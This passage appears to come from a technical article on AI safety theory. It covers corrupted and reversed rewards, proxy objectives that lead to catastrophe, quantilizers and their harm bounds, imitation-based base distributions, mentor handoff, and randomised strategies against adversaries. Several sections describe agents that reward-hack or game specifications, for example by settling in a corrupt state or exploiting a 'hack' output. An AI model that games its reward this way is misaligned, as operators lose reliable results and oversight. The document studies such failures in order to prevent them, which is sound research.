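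A system that maximises a reward will raise its score whether the reward is correct or reversed, so operators cannot tell from the score whether the system is helping or doing harm. To check the reward's sign, they need a measurement that a reversal would not affect, such as a person reading and judging the output.

### Mirror-image worlds

Everitt and colleagues proved a No Free Lunch theorem for the case where no such measurement exists. The agent receives a true reward between 0 and 1 at each step but sees only an observed reward, which may be corrupted in any way.

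The proof compares each possible world with its reversed counterpart from earlier, in which a state's true reward is 1 − R instead of R but the observed rewards are the same. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor shows the maximum whenever it stands in the shower. The robot might conclude that the shower has broken its sensor and bake cakes instead. But the reward for cakes may be the corrupted one and standing in the shower may really be good, and the robot can't tell which is true from anything it observes.

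Because the observations are identical, any policy behaves in the same way in both worlds. Suppose that it collects a total true reward of T over t steps in the first world. It then collects t − T in the mirror world. Let M be the most that any policy could collect in the first world and m the least. The policy's regrets are:

- M − T in the first world
- (t − m) − (t − T) = T − m in the mirror world

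These two regrets add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst possible policy in the first world, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Applying this to the pair of worlds where M − m is largest proves the theorem that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum.

With the ten actions worth 1 to 10, a uniform draw reaches this limit. Its regret is 4.5, half the maximum of 9, whether the ranking is right or reversed.

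Everitt and colleagues conclude that without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can outperform a random one. This supports randomness less than it may seem to, because if a world and its mirror image are equally likely, every policy averages half a point per step. A random agent then does no better than one that stands in the shower.

Randomness helps only people who care about the worst case, and the advantage can be small. Suppose that one of ten options is worth 1, the others are worth 0, and the observed rewards carry no information. The worst-case regret is 1 for picking any one option and 0.9 for a uniform draw. Over many steps, an agent could also average 0.9 without randomness by taking each option in turn.

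The theorem also depends on extreme corruption being possible. If the observed rewards are all correct in one world, they are wrong in the mirror world for every state except those worth exactly 0.5. Designers who are confident that most of the observed rewards are correct can therefore rule out the mirror world.

But ruling it out doesn't make optimisation safe. In another of the paper's results, the agent can go to any state and stay there, good states are plentiful, and corruption may affect as few as two states. The agent explores and then settles in the state that looks best. The same observations could always have come from a world in which that state is the worst and the state that looked worst is the best. With 100 states open to corruption, the agent's regret in that world is 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true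 reward does just as badly.

Choosing one of those states uniformly at random would give a regret of at most about 0.5, since the paper assumes that at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Choosing only among the states with high observed rewards can reduce the regret further, and Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that does this, called a quantilizer.

### Objectives that are wrong without being reversed

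An objective can produce the worst possible result without being reversed. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. To reach the goal, worth a large reward M, it must pass through an intermediate state worth −1. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability. In the common and intermediate states, the agent can either stay or try to move on.

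People value the intermediate state because it leads to the goal, but a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward the state for its own sake. Suppose M is 20, attempts to leave the common state succeed 1% of the time, and the proxy gives the intermediate state 1 point instead of −1. An agent that maximises the proxy moves to the intermediate state and stays there forever. Its average true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. The best policy averages 0.19. An agent that flips a coin between moving and staying averages 0.09, because it sometimes reaches the goal and never gets stuck.

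*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), also by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, examines how often to expect such cases in general. It considers objectives that score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them, and compares two ways a system can be ignorant.

An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. An uninformed reward contains no such information either, but the agent optimising it knows the environment well. A superintelligent robot maximising the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary formula. Marklund and colleagues argue that the first robot is useless but harmless, while the second is likely to be catastrophic because it is competent.

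A catastrophe here means performance below a threshold that lies between two limits. The upper limit is the value of the best uninformed policy, which doesn't have to be random; doing nothing also counts. The lower limit is the average value of optimising the best uninformed reward plus half its standard deviation. The argument doesn't require optimising the exact negative of the true reward, which would typically be much worse than either limit.

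### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem gives the least information that a proxy reward must contain about the true reward if a highly capable agent is to optimise it without catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/A) · D

A is the attainability, the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the highest such figure for any outcome. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold v and one with a probability equal to the baseline w:

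D = v · log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))

The factor 1/A appears because the designers must specify the reward before anyone knows which outcomes are possible. The proxy ranks outcomes from best to worst, and the agent goes down the ranking until it reaches one it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will typically pass about a million outcomes first. The designers can't know in advance where it will stop, so they have to make sure that the outcomes are good all the way down to that point.

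If the attainability is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline is 0.01, then D is 2.33 bits, and the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about the true reward. A person who chooses the better of two answers provides at most one bit, so designers with no other source of information would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

| Attainability | Baseline | Minimum information |
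|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 2,300 bits |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 2.3 million bits |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.000001 | 9 million bits |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 2.3 billion bits |

Attainability affects the requirement far more than the baseline does. Making outcomes 1,000 times less attainable multiplies the requirement by 1,000, while making the baseline 10,000 times smaller only quadruples it.

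It is less clear whether these quantities are out of reach. The 2.3 million bits are about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs take up. A reward model built from a language model also starts with a great deal of information about what people value, so human comparisons don't have to supply all of it.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out an acceptable outcome can take far less information than describing one in full. If one outcome in a million is acceptable, identifying one takes only about 20 bits. It would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were acceptable.

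### Optimising a little

A proxy with too little information to be safe under full optimisation can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the limit on information, some proxy within that limit does better than the best uninformed policy, as long as the agent optimises the proxy only weakly. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", requires that some of the best uninformed policies do better than others in the actual environment.

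The agent in the theorem starts from a uniform choice among those policies and pays a KL penalty for moving away from it. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. As the agent begins to optimise, its average true reward rises at a rate of

c · (variance of the true reward among the starting policies)

where c is the strength of the copy. The noise has no effect at this stage because it is as likely to point the right way as the wrong way.

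The result holds only if c is positive. If the proxy is reversed, c is negative and the average falls. The ten actions worth 1 to 10 have a variance of 8.25, and a penalty of λ = 10 in the earlier table of KL penalties is an optimisation strength of 0.1, so the formula gives a change of about 0.8 points in either direction. The actual average is 6.3 if the ranking is right and 4.7 if it is reversed, compared with 5.5 for a uniform draw.

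If the sign is right with probability p, the expected rate of improvement is (2p − 1) times the rate for a correct proxy, which is positive whenever p is above one half. This refines the break-even rule, since even when a random draw beats full optimisation, a draw that leans slightly in the more likely direction does better still, unless the two directions are equally likely.

Suppose the worst of the ten actions is again worth −1,000 and p is 0.8. Full optimisation averages −192 and a uniform draw averages −94.6. If the system instead makes each action's probability proportional to exp(0.2 × its proxy score), the average improves to about −63, but stopping is still better than all three.

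### Testing the assumptions

The information theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about another that is almost the same. Real reward models, however, are useful because they generalise from the examples they have seen. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the theorem.

They prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but rewards are still independent across groups. The formula is the same, except that A is now the probability that the agent can reach the group at all. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

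How much it helps depends on how strong that tendency is. Suppose each group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If the outcomes in a group are always either all attainable or all unattainable, the proxy still needs 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently of one another, the chance that at least one is attainable is about one in 1,000, and the requirement falls to 2,300 bits. Neither calculation covers generalisation between groups, such as learning from a few cases that deceiving people is usually bad.

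The theorem also assumes that the designers fix the reward before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could do better by continuing to correct the reward as they watch the agent act, or by letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

The case for randomness depends most on the assumption that uninformed behaviour is harmless, which Marklund and colleagues do not prove. In the simplified model that explains their theorem, they require a policy chosen without information to be more likely to be safe than an outcome chosen without information. Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would be unlikely to write a change that anyone accepted, and the grid would keep running as before.

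The coding agent is harmless because other people and programs are already running the grid. An aircraft in flight has no such protection if the system flying it acts at random. Almost any policy chosen without information about the aircraft would crash it, so the best uninformed policy has about the same value as optimising an arbitrary objective. This leaves no room for a threshold between the two values, so D is zero and the theorem places no requirement on the proxy.

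How safe a random choice is also depends on the set of actions. An agent that types random characters will rarely produce a working command, but one that picks at random from a list of working commands could delete a database or send a payment, because whoever wrote the list has already done the part that takes skill.

The break-even rule can take the cost of random behaviour into account. Measure G and L from a harmless outcome, such as a safe stop, and suppose that a random draw loses D points on average (here D is a cost, not a divergence). The draw then beats both optimising and reversing when

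(G + D)/(G + L) < p < (L − D)/(G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 9, a random draw that loses 2 points beats the alternatives only when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and one that loses 4 points or more never does. If random commands would crash an aircraft as surely as reversed ones, D is 9. The pilot should then take over, or test the controls with a small movement while there is still enough height to recover.

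## Theory: quantilizers and their guarantees

A uniform draw is unaffected by the proxy's errors, but it also discards the proxy's useful information. A quantilizer uses the proxy only to narrow a trusted base distribution, then chooses at random from what remains. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the proposal at an AI ethics workshop in 2016.

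### Drawing from the top of the base distribution

A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by proxy reward. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their probabilities under a base distribution add up to a chosen fraction q, then draws one of them in proportion to those probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10% of the base distribution. With q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it maximises proxy reward among the actions the base distribution might produce.

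An agent with too many actions to list can approximate a quantilizer by sampling. If q is 10%, for example, it could draw 10,000 actions from the base, score them and pick at random from the best 1,000. A smaller q requires more samples. If q is one in a million, a batch of 10,000 will usually contain no action from the top fraction. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of forum posts on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

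The safety guarantee follows from the definition. Let D(a) be the base probability of an action and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Above the cut-off, Q(a) is D(a)/q, and below it Q(a) is 0. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, which is never more than D(a)/q. So for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be any harm that the proxy leaves out, with the one condition that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

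expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the base

Nobody has to know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and the one that the proxy ranks first truly costs 1,000,000.

| Rule | Chance of the costly action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from the base | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 10,000 |
| Maximise 10% of the time, otherwise draw from the base | 10.09% | 100,900 |
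| Maximise | 100% | 1,000,000 |

The quantilizer's cost is exactly ten times the base's, so the bound can't be improved. The mixture in the third row is a simple way of adding randomness to a bad policy. It copies the base 90% of the time, but its cost is ten times the quantilizer's. A result in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Among policies within a given total variation distance of the base, the one that scores best on the proxy raises the probability of proxy-optimal actions only. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. The quantilizer is far safer than the mixture, even though by this measure it is 0.9 from the base and the mixture is only 0.1 away.

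A limit on KL divergence doesn't give the same protection either. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A policy that takes a one-in-a-billion action 10% of the time and otherwise copies the base has a divergence of only about 1.7 nats. The quantilizer would take that action at most once in 100 million choices. *MONA* (2025), a paper on multi-step reward hacking, says that keeping a policy close to a safe one has the drawback that the "distance" is unrelated to risk. The quantilizer's cap on probabilities is also a distance measure, but it directly limits expected harm.

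### The best guarantee, and how to choose q

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm earns more proxy reward. Suppose operators will accept up to 1/q times the base's expected harm, whatever the harm turns out to be. Then no action can have a probability above D(a)/q, because otherwise a harm caused by that action alone would exceed the limit. A quantilizer earns the most proxy reward under this cap because it gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

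The guarantee depends on randomness. An agent that always takes the same action gives it a probability of 1, which is 1,000 times its base probability in the example above. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) points out that when actions vary continuously, each action has a base probability of zero, so the possible harm has no limit. This applies even to an agent that picks the action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to human demonstrations.

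The previous section showed that when the operators' beliefs are fixed, some single action is always at least as good as a lottery. Taylor's operators know only the average harm under the base and have no beliefs about which actions cause it. They want a guarantee that holds even if an opponent sees the agent's probabilities and then chooses which actions are harmful.

To choose q, operators need an estimate of that average, k. The true reward is then at least the quantilizer's average proxy reward minus k/q. If the proxy scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q, so the guarantee is

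1 − q − k/q

With k = 0.01, it works out as follows:

| q | Average proxy reward | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the base) | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | −9.0 |

The best choice is q = √k. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has no better guarantee than copying the base, because the extra proxy reward is no larger than the extra harm it might do. Choosing q well therefore requires a good estimate of k. *MONA* says the main shortcoming of quantilizing is that it is hard to assess what counts as "good enough".

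A smaller q can reduce the true reward as well as weaken the guarantee. Gans describes a language model with three possible outputs. Two are common, with base probabilities of 49% each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is a rare "hack" with a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but its proxy reward is the highest, just above that of the best output. Drawing from the base gives an average acceptability of 0.743, and maximising the proxy reward gives 0.4. A 0.5-quantilizer would average 0.88, since the hack makes up only 4% of the top half. A 0.1-quantilizer would average 0.8, and a q below about 0.064 would do worse than the base. With these numbers, a KL penalty could achieve at most about 0.86.

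### Quantilizing a reversed proxy

Now suppose true rewards are spread evenly between −1 and 1 under the base distribution, and the proxy is their negative. A random draw from the base distribution averages 0, and a maximiser gets −1. A 0.1-quantilizer averages −0.9, because the tenth of actions with the highest proxy rewards has the lowest true rewards.

The bound on harm still holds, but it is too loose to be useful. If harm is the amount by which the true reward falls below 0, the base averages 0.25 and the quantilizer 0.9. The bound is 2.5, which is more harm than even the worst action can cause. Quantilizing limits harm that is rare under the base, but about half of the base's actions are harmful when the proxy is reversed.

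Taylor's analysis suggests that operators who suspect a complete reversal should keep the agent from acting. In a later version of the argument, the agent can also choose to do nothing, which is worth 0, and it acts only if its guarantee is positive. With scores spread evenly between −1 and 1, that requires k to be less than 0.25. A complete reversal makes the proxy wrong by 1 point on average, so protecting against one would require setting k to 1, and the agent would never act.

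Quantilizing becomes more attractive when a reversal is unlikely but would be disastrous. Suppose one in 10,000 of the base's actions is a catastrophe worth −1,000, and the proxy is right with probability 0.9.

| Rule | Proxy right | Proxy reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 1 | −1,000 | −99.1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.9 | −1.9 | 0.62 |
| Draw from the base | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

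Quantilizing is the best of the four when the proxy's probability of being right is between about 0.68 and 0.9999. Stopping is better below that range, and maximising is better above it. The quantilizer does well because it loses only a tenth of a point when the proxy is right, and a reversed quantilizer causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 choices instead of every time.

Forum readers have asked why quantilizers don't also cut off the very top of the ranking, where the worst surprises are most likely. That would help in this example, where an agent that skipped the top 0.01% and took the next action would average about 0.8. But it works only because the example fixes how many catastrophes there are and where a reversal puts them. An opponent who could place the harm would put it just below the cut. Trimming the top makes sense when operators have evidence that the proxy's errors are concentrated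 there.

### When hidden value can be positive

Taylor's guarantee assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make an action worse. Carey examined what happens without this assumption. In Carey's framework, an action's true reward is its proxy reward plus a hidden reward, and the hidden reward averages at least −k over the human demonstrations. Carey reasoned that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will show it in the demonstrations.

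The best strategy depends on how large or small the hidden reward can be. Here U is the proxy reward and U_q is its average over the top fraction q.

| Hidden reward of any action | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilize | U_q − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximise or imitate, whichever is higher | Highest U − c, or average U − k |
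| No limit either way | Imitate | Average U − k |

With c = 0, the first row is Taylor's guarantee. If hidden benefits are possible, a 0.1-quantilizer loses 9 points of that guarantee for each point of c. The demonstrations might contain large hidden harms that equally large hidden benefits cancel out, and the quantilizer can make the harmful actions ten times as likely while never taking the beneficial ones. MIRI notes a related weakness in its announcement, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Many ordinary decisions may have such extreme values over the long run. People can't foresee the distant effects, so the good and bad ones average out, but a much more capable agent might be able to tell them apart.

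In the second row, a quantilizer does worst when every action it might take has a hidden reward of −c and large benefits among the actions it never takes keep the average up. It then gets U_q − c, which is less than the maximiser's guarantee. With no limits in either direction, any departure from the demonstrations is risky, because an action that the agent takes more often than the demonstrators did could carry an unlimited loss.

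If the proxy U is reversed, so that the true reward is −U, the hidden reward is −2U. In the example above it ranges from −2 to 2 and averages 0, so k is 0 and c is 2 in both directions. The guarantee for a 0.1-quantilizer is then 0.9 − 18 = −17.1, which is useless because no action is worth less than −1. Maximising guarantees −1 and imitating guarantees 0. Carey's results therefore favour imitation when a sign flip is suspected, and quantilizing has an advantage only in tasks where the system has little chance of doing good that its proxy doesn't measure.

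### Corrupted states

Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to corrupted rewards. Their quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, goes to it and stays there.

The proof makes three assumptions. The agent can reach any state and remain there, at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt, and good states are plentiful, so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states pass any threshold δ. In the worst case, all the corrupt states pass the threshold and are truly worth 0. They then make up at most f/(1 − δ) of the states that pass, and the others are worth at least δ. The agent's regret per step is therefore at most

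1 − δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ))

Raising the threshold improves the states the agent is likely to pick but leaves fewer good states to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which limits regret to 1 − (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06, compared with almost 1 for an agent that settles in the best-looking state.

If 1% of the states are corrupt, the bound rises to 0.19. At about 8.6% it reaches 0.5, the limit for a uniform draw, and above that the uniform draw has the better guarantee. A full reversal can corrupt every state, so the bound gives no protection against it.

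Soft-max and ε-greedy agents have no such guarantee, as we saw in the earlier example where most actions lead to a corrupt state. If 99 of 100 actions lead there, even an ε-greedy agent that acts at random half the time reaches the good state only 0.5% of the time.

A quantilizer that uses the 100 actions as its base would fail too. All 99 bad actions have higher observed rewards than the good one, so a 0.1-quantilizer would never pick the good one. The quantilizer has to draw from the two states instead, as the agent in the paper does. Designers therefore have to decide which options the base distribution covers as well as how likely each one is.

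In most tasks, an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place. Drawing at random from high-scoring policies is a poor substitute, because they could all lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues' general agent instead looks for policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, and is more likely to pick a policy whose reward comes from many states. Such a policy does badly only if a large share of those states are corrupt.

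This version is impractical because the agent has to estimate the value of every fixed policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. With 10 actions and 100 states, there are 10^100 such policies. The guarantee is also weaker. In the paper's example, a policy cycles through four states, only two of which give a reward. That limits δ to 0.5, so the regret bound can't be lower than 0.5.

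### Many decisions in a row

A quantilizer that makes a series of decisions can do far more harm than the bound for one decision suggests. Taylor's example has two games, in each of which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. If it quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. The base distribution produces such a pair with probability 1/64, so any harm specific to those pairs becomes 64 times as likely. If the agent instead quantilizes over pairs of numbers, it picks from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, so harm becomes at most 8 times as likely.

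Over n separate decisions, the multiplier can reach (1/q)^n. Even with q = 0.5, it passes a million after 20 decisions. Keeping it below 10 over those 20 decisions would require a q of about 0.89 for each, which leaves little room for improvement over the base.

The problem disappears if the harms of separate decisions add up, since the total is then at most 1/q times the base's total. But harm can also come from the pattern of decisions. Taylor imagines a trading program that buys or sells one share each minute, while another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and eventually runs the record as a program. Each trade has a probability of one half under the base, so no single trade looks unusual. The complete sequence could still form a dangerous program that the base would almost never produce.

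Vanessa Kosoy, whose 2018 posts on the subject LessWrong also lists, extended quantilizing to tasks in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. An unknown harm attaches to each state. Operators know only that it averages at most η per step under a trusted reference policy. The policy with the best guarantee is the one that maximises

average proxy reward − η · M

where M is the largest ratio, over all states, between the time the agent spends there and the time the reference policy spends there. (Both are averages that may count later steps for less.)

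Suppose a maintenance robot's reference policy spends 90% of its time in a corridor, 9% in a workshop and 1% in a server room, and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2 per step. If η is 0.05, copying the reference policy guarantees 0.11 − 0.05 = 0.06. Staying in the server room earns 2 but has M = 100, so its guarantee is 2 − 5 = −3. If the robot can divide its time freely, the policy with the highest guarantee spends 90% of its time in the workshop and 10% in the server room. It earns 1.1 with M = 10, which guarantees 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. This policy is a 0.1-quantilizer over the robot's time. In most tasks the robot can't divide its time freely, because it has to pass through some states to reach others.

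Kosoy proved that this policy needs no memory of how the agent reached its current state, and that with standard discounting it can use the same rule at every step. An algorithm can find the policy in polynomial time. The main difference from ordinary optimisation is that the policy may have to choose at random.

Kosoy's method still assumes that harms add up from state to state. It could cover the trading program only if each possible record of past trades counted as a separate state. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records of a million trades, so even an algorithm that is efficient in the number of states would be impractical.

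### Is a quantilizer just an optimiser with a short output?

A 2021 post listed by LessWrong argues that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimiser that can output only a limited number of bits. Suppose the base distribution gives every n-bit plan a probability of at least 2^−n. If the quantilizer samples from the top q = 2^−n of that distribution, every plan it can choose scores at least as well on the proxy as the best n-bit plan. For example, a quantilizer with q = 2^−20, or about one in a million, does at least as well on the proxy as an optimiser choosing among all 20-bit plans. The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because AI safety researchers had already considered limiting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory.

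The equivalence is sound, but the conclusion depends on the base distribution. If the base consists of random bits fed to a computer, a short harmful program is quite likely to appear. If it consists of human decisions, 20 bits are only enough to pick out something a person would do about once in a million decisions. The same applies to drawing N outputs from the base and keeping the best, which makes no output more than N times as likely as it was under the base. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a stronger guarantee for that method when the comparison policy also stays within such a ratio of the base.

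The objection identifies a real limit. If people would come up with a useful plan only once in a billion tries, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to choose it reliably, and its harm bound is then a billion times the base's. Marklund and colleagues interpret KL penalties and early stopping as limits on how much an agent learns about its environment, and similarly note that such limits also reduce the value the system can produce.

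### Where a trusted base comes from

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. MIRI's announcement suggests weighting actions by how likely a person would be to perform them. An agent asked to reduce cancer would then be unlikely to do it by spreading some other fatal disease, even if that plan scored highly on its objective. An older objection to agents that settle for a good enough result is that they might achieve it by building a maximiser. The same weighting makes this unlikely for a quantilizer, provided that people would seldom do it.

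People do make dangerous mistakes. If demonstrators cause a disaster once in 10,000 actions, a 0.1-quantilizer could cause one once in 1,000. This worst case occurs when all the disastrous actions score in the top tenth, as they might if cutting corners raises the proxy reward. If disasters are unrelated to the score, the rate stays at one in 10,000.

Designers rarely know the demonstrators' actual probabilities, so they usually train a model to imitate the demonstrators and use that as the base. Cohen and colleagues show why this can fail. Training penalises the imitator for giving a low probability to things people do, but does much less to stop the imitator from giving some probability to things people would never do. Suppose the demonstrator never takes an action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. A policy that copies the imitator then has zero divergence from the imitator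 but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event happens, then predicts that the demonstrator will maximise the proxy. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so if the second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−Δ of the first one's weight. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the maximising policy at least roughly that much probability, even if no demonstrator would follow it.

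More data helps very little. The theorem relies on an event that is simple to describe and has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues analyse KL penalties, but they describe quantilizing as closely related, and the result has consequences for it too. If the extra program takes 1,000 bits, the maximising policy has a base probability of about 1 in 10 to the power of 301. A single choice by a 0.1-quantilizer makes that policy at most ten times as likely, which is still negligible. But an agent that quantilizes each step separately can multiply the probability by ten every time, and after about 300 steps the bound no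 longer rules out full maximisation. An imitated base is therefore most dangerous when the agent quantilizes repeatedly.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that is still reasonably plausible. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 20% and 80%, and another gives them 30% and 70%. The imitator uses 20% and 70%, and asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time. As long as the true description of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action. A quantilizer built on it would then keep its 1/q bound relative to the real demonstrator.

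Requests for help become rare in the long run, because the cubes of their probabilities add up to a finite total. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator or approximate it efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards it, though they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor instead of randomising. The agent's rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it considers a very large negative reward, −L, possible. Once it has seen consistently high rewards, it avoids new schemes that might plausibly lead to −L. The mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold.

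They prove that the agent's average regret compared with its best mentor shrinks towards zero, while it hands over control for exploration less and less often. They also prove that no kind of event with a simple enough description happens while the agent is optimising unless a mentor has already caused one. This protects against unprecedented disasters, but it doesn't correct a reward with the wrong sign. The agent would still learn to pursue that reward, and could repeat any harmful act that a mentor had committed once.

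## Theory: opponents who predict an action or choose the reward

The earlier argument for choosing a single best action fails against an opponent who can respond, because every fixed action may then be bad. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins a point if the sides match and loses one if they differ.

Suppose a system plays as the first player and its opponent has read its source code. If the system always shows heads, the opponent shows tails and wins every round. A more complicated deterministic rule fails the same way, because the opponent can run it too. If the system flips a fair coin, the opponent knows the policy but can't predict the flip, so the system wins half the rounds on average whatever the opponent shows.

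John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a strategy like this exists far more generally. His minimax theorem covers two-player games in which each player has finitely many actions and one player's gain is the other's loss. If x and y are the two players' probabilities and u is the first player's average gain, then

max over x of (min over y of u) = min over y of (max over x of u)

The left side is what the first player can guarantee when the opponent knows x in advance. The right side is what the first player can get after learning y. The two are equal when players can randomise, so revealing the probabilities doesn't reduce what the first player can guarantee. The gap can be large if players can't randomise. In matching pennies, for example, a player who has to show a side first always loses to one who shows it last.

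### One guard and two targets

Suppose a guard can protect one of two targets, worth 3 and 1. An attacker has watched long enough to know how often the guard covers each target, but not where the guard is today. The attacker chooses a target and gains its value if the guard isn't there.

If the guard covers the first target with probability p, an attack on that target causes an average loss of 3(1 − p), and an attack on the second causes an average loss of p. The attacker chooses the target with the larger average loss, so the defender does best by making the two equal, at p = 3/4, which limits the average loss to 0.75. No rule can do better, because an attacker who picks the first target a quarter of the time causes an average loss of 0.75 wherever the guard goes.

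The table gives the defender's average loss under four rules. The last two columns change one assumption each.

| Guard's rule | Attacker knows only the probabilities | Attacker also sees where the guard is | Targets are really worth 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cover the first | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cover the first with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Fair coin | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always cover the second | 3 | 3 | 1 |

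Choosing by a fair coin is worse than always guarding the more valuable target, because it leaves that target open half the time. Guarding that target with probability p improves on the fixed rule only when p is between 2/3 and 1. A guard who normally covers it but chooses uniformly at random on some days does best by randomising on half of all days. Randomising on more than two thirds of days is worse than never randomising.

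The best mixture also depends on secrecy. The 3/4 rule remains best if the attacker learns the guard's position on up to a third of days. Above that, the guard should always cover the first target.

The last column shows what happens if the defender mixes up the two values. The 3/4 rule then loses 2.25, which is more than the fair coin loses. If the defender doesn't know which target is worth 3, the fair coin has the best guarantee, just as a uniform draw did in the No Free Lunch theorem. A defender who can rank the targets should use the ranking to set the probabilities.

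### Announcing the probabilities

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued in 1934 that a firm competing with one rival can gain by committing to its output first. The guard's game has this form, but committing neither helps nor hurts the guard, because the attacker gains exactly what the guard loses.

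Committing publicly to a random strategy can help the defender when the two sides value the targets differently. Suppose the defender still loses 3 from a successful attack on the first target or 1 from one on the second, but the attacker gains 1 from either. If neither side can observe the other's strategy, then in equilibrium the guard covers each target half the time, the attacker picks the first target a quarter of the time, and the defender loses 0.75 on average. If the guard instead commits publicly to covering the first target 51% of the time, the attacker prefers the second, and the defender's average loss falls to 0.51.

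The 51% rule relies on knowing what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to cause as much damage as possible would respond by attacking the first target, causing an average loss of 1.47. Under the 3/4 rule, the average loss never exceeds 0.75, whatever the attacker wants.

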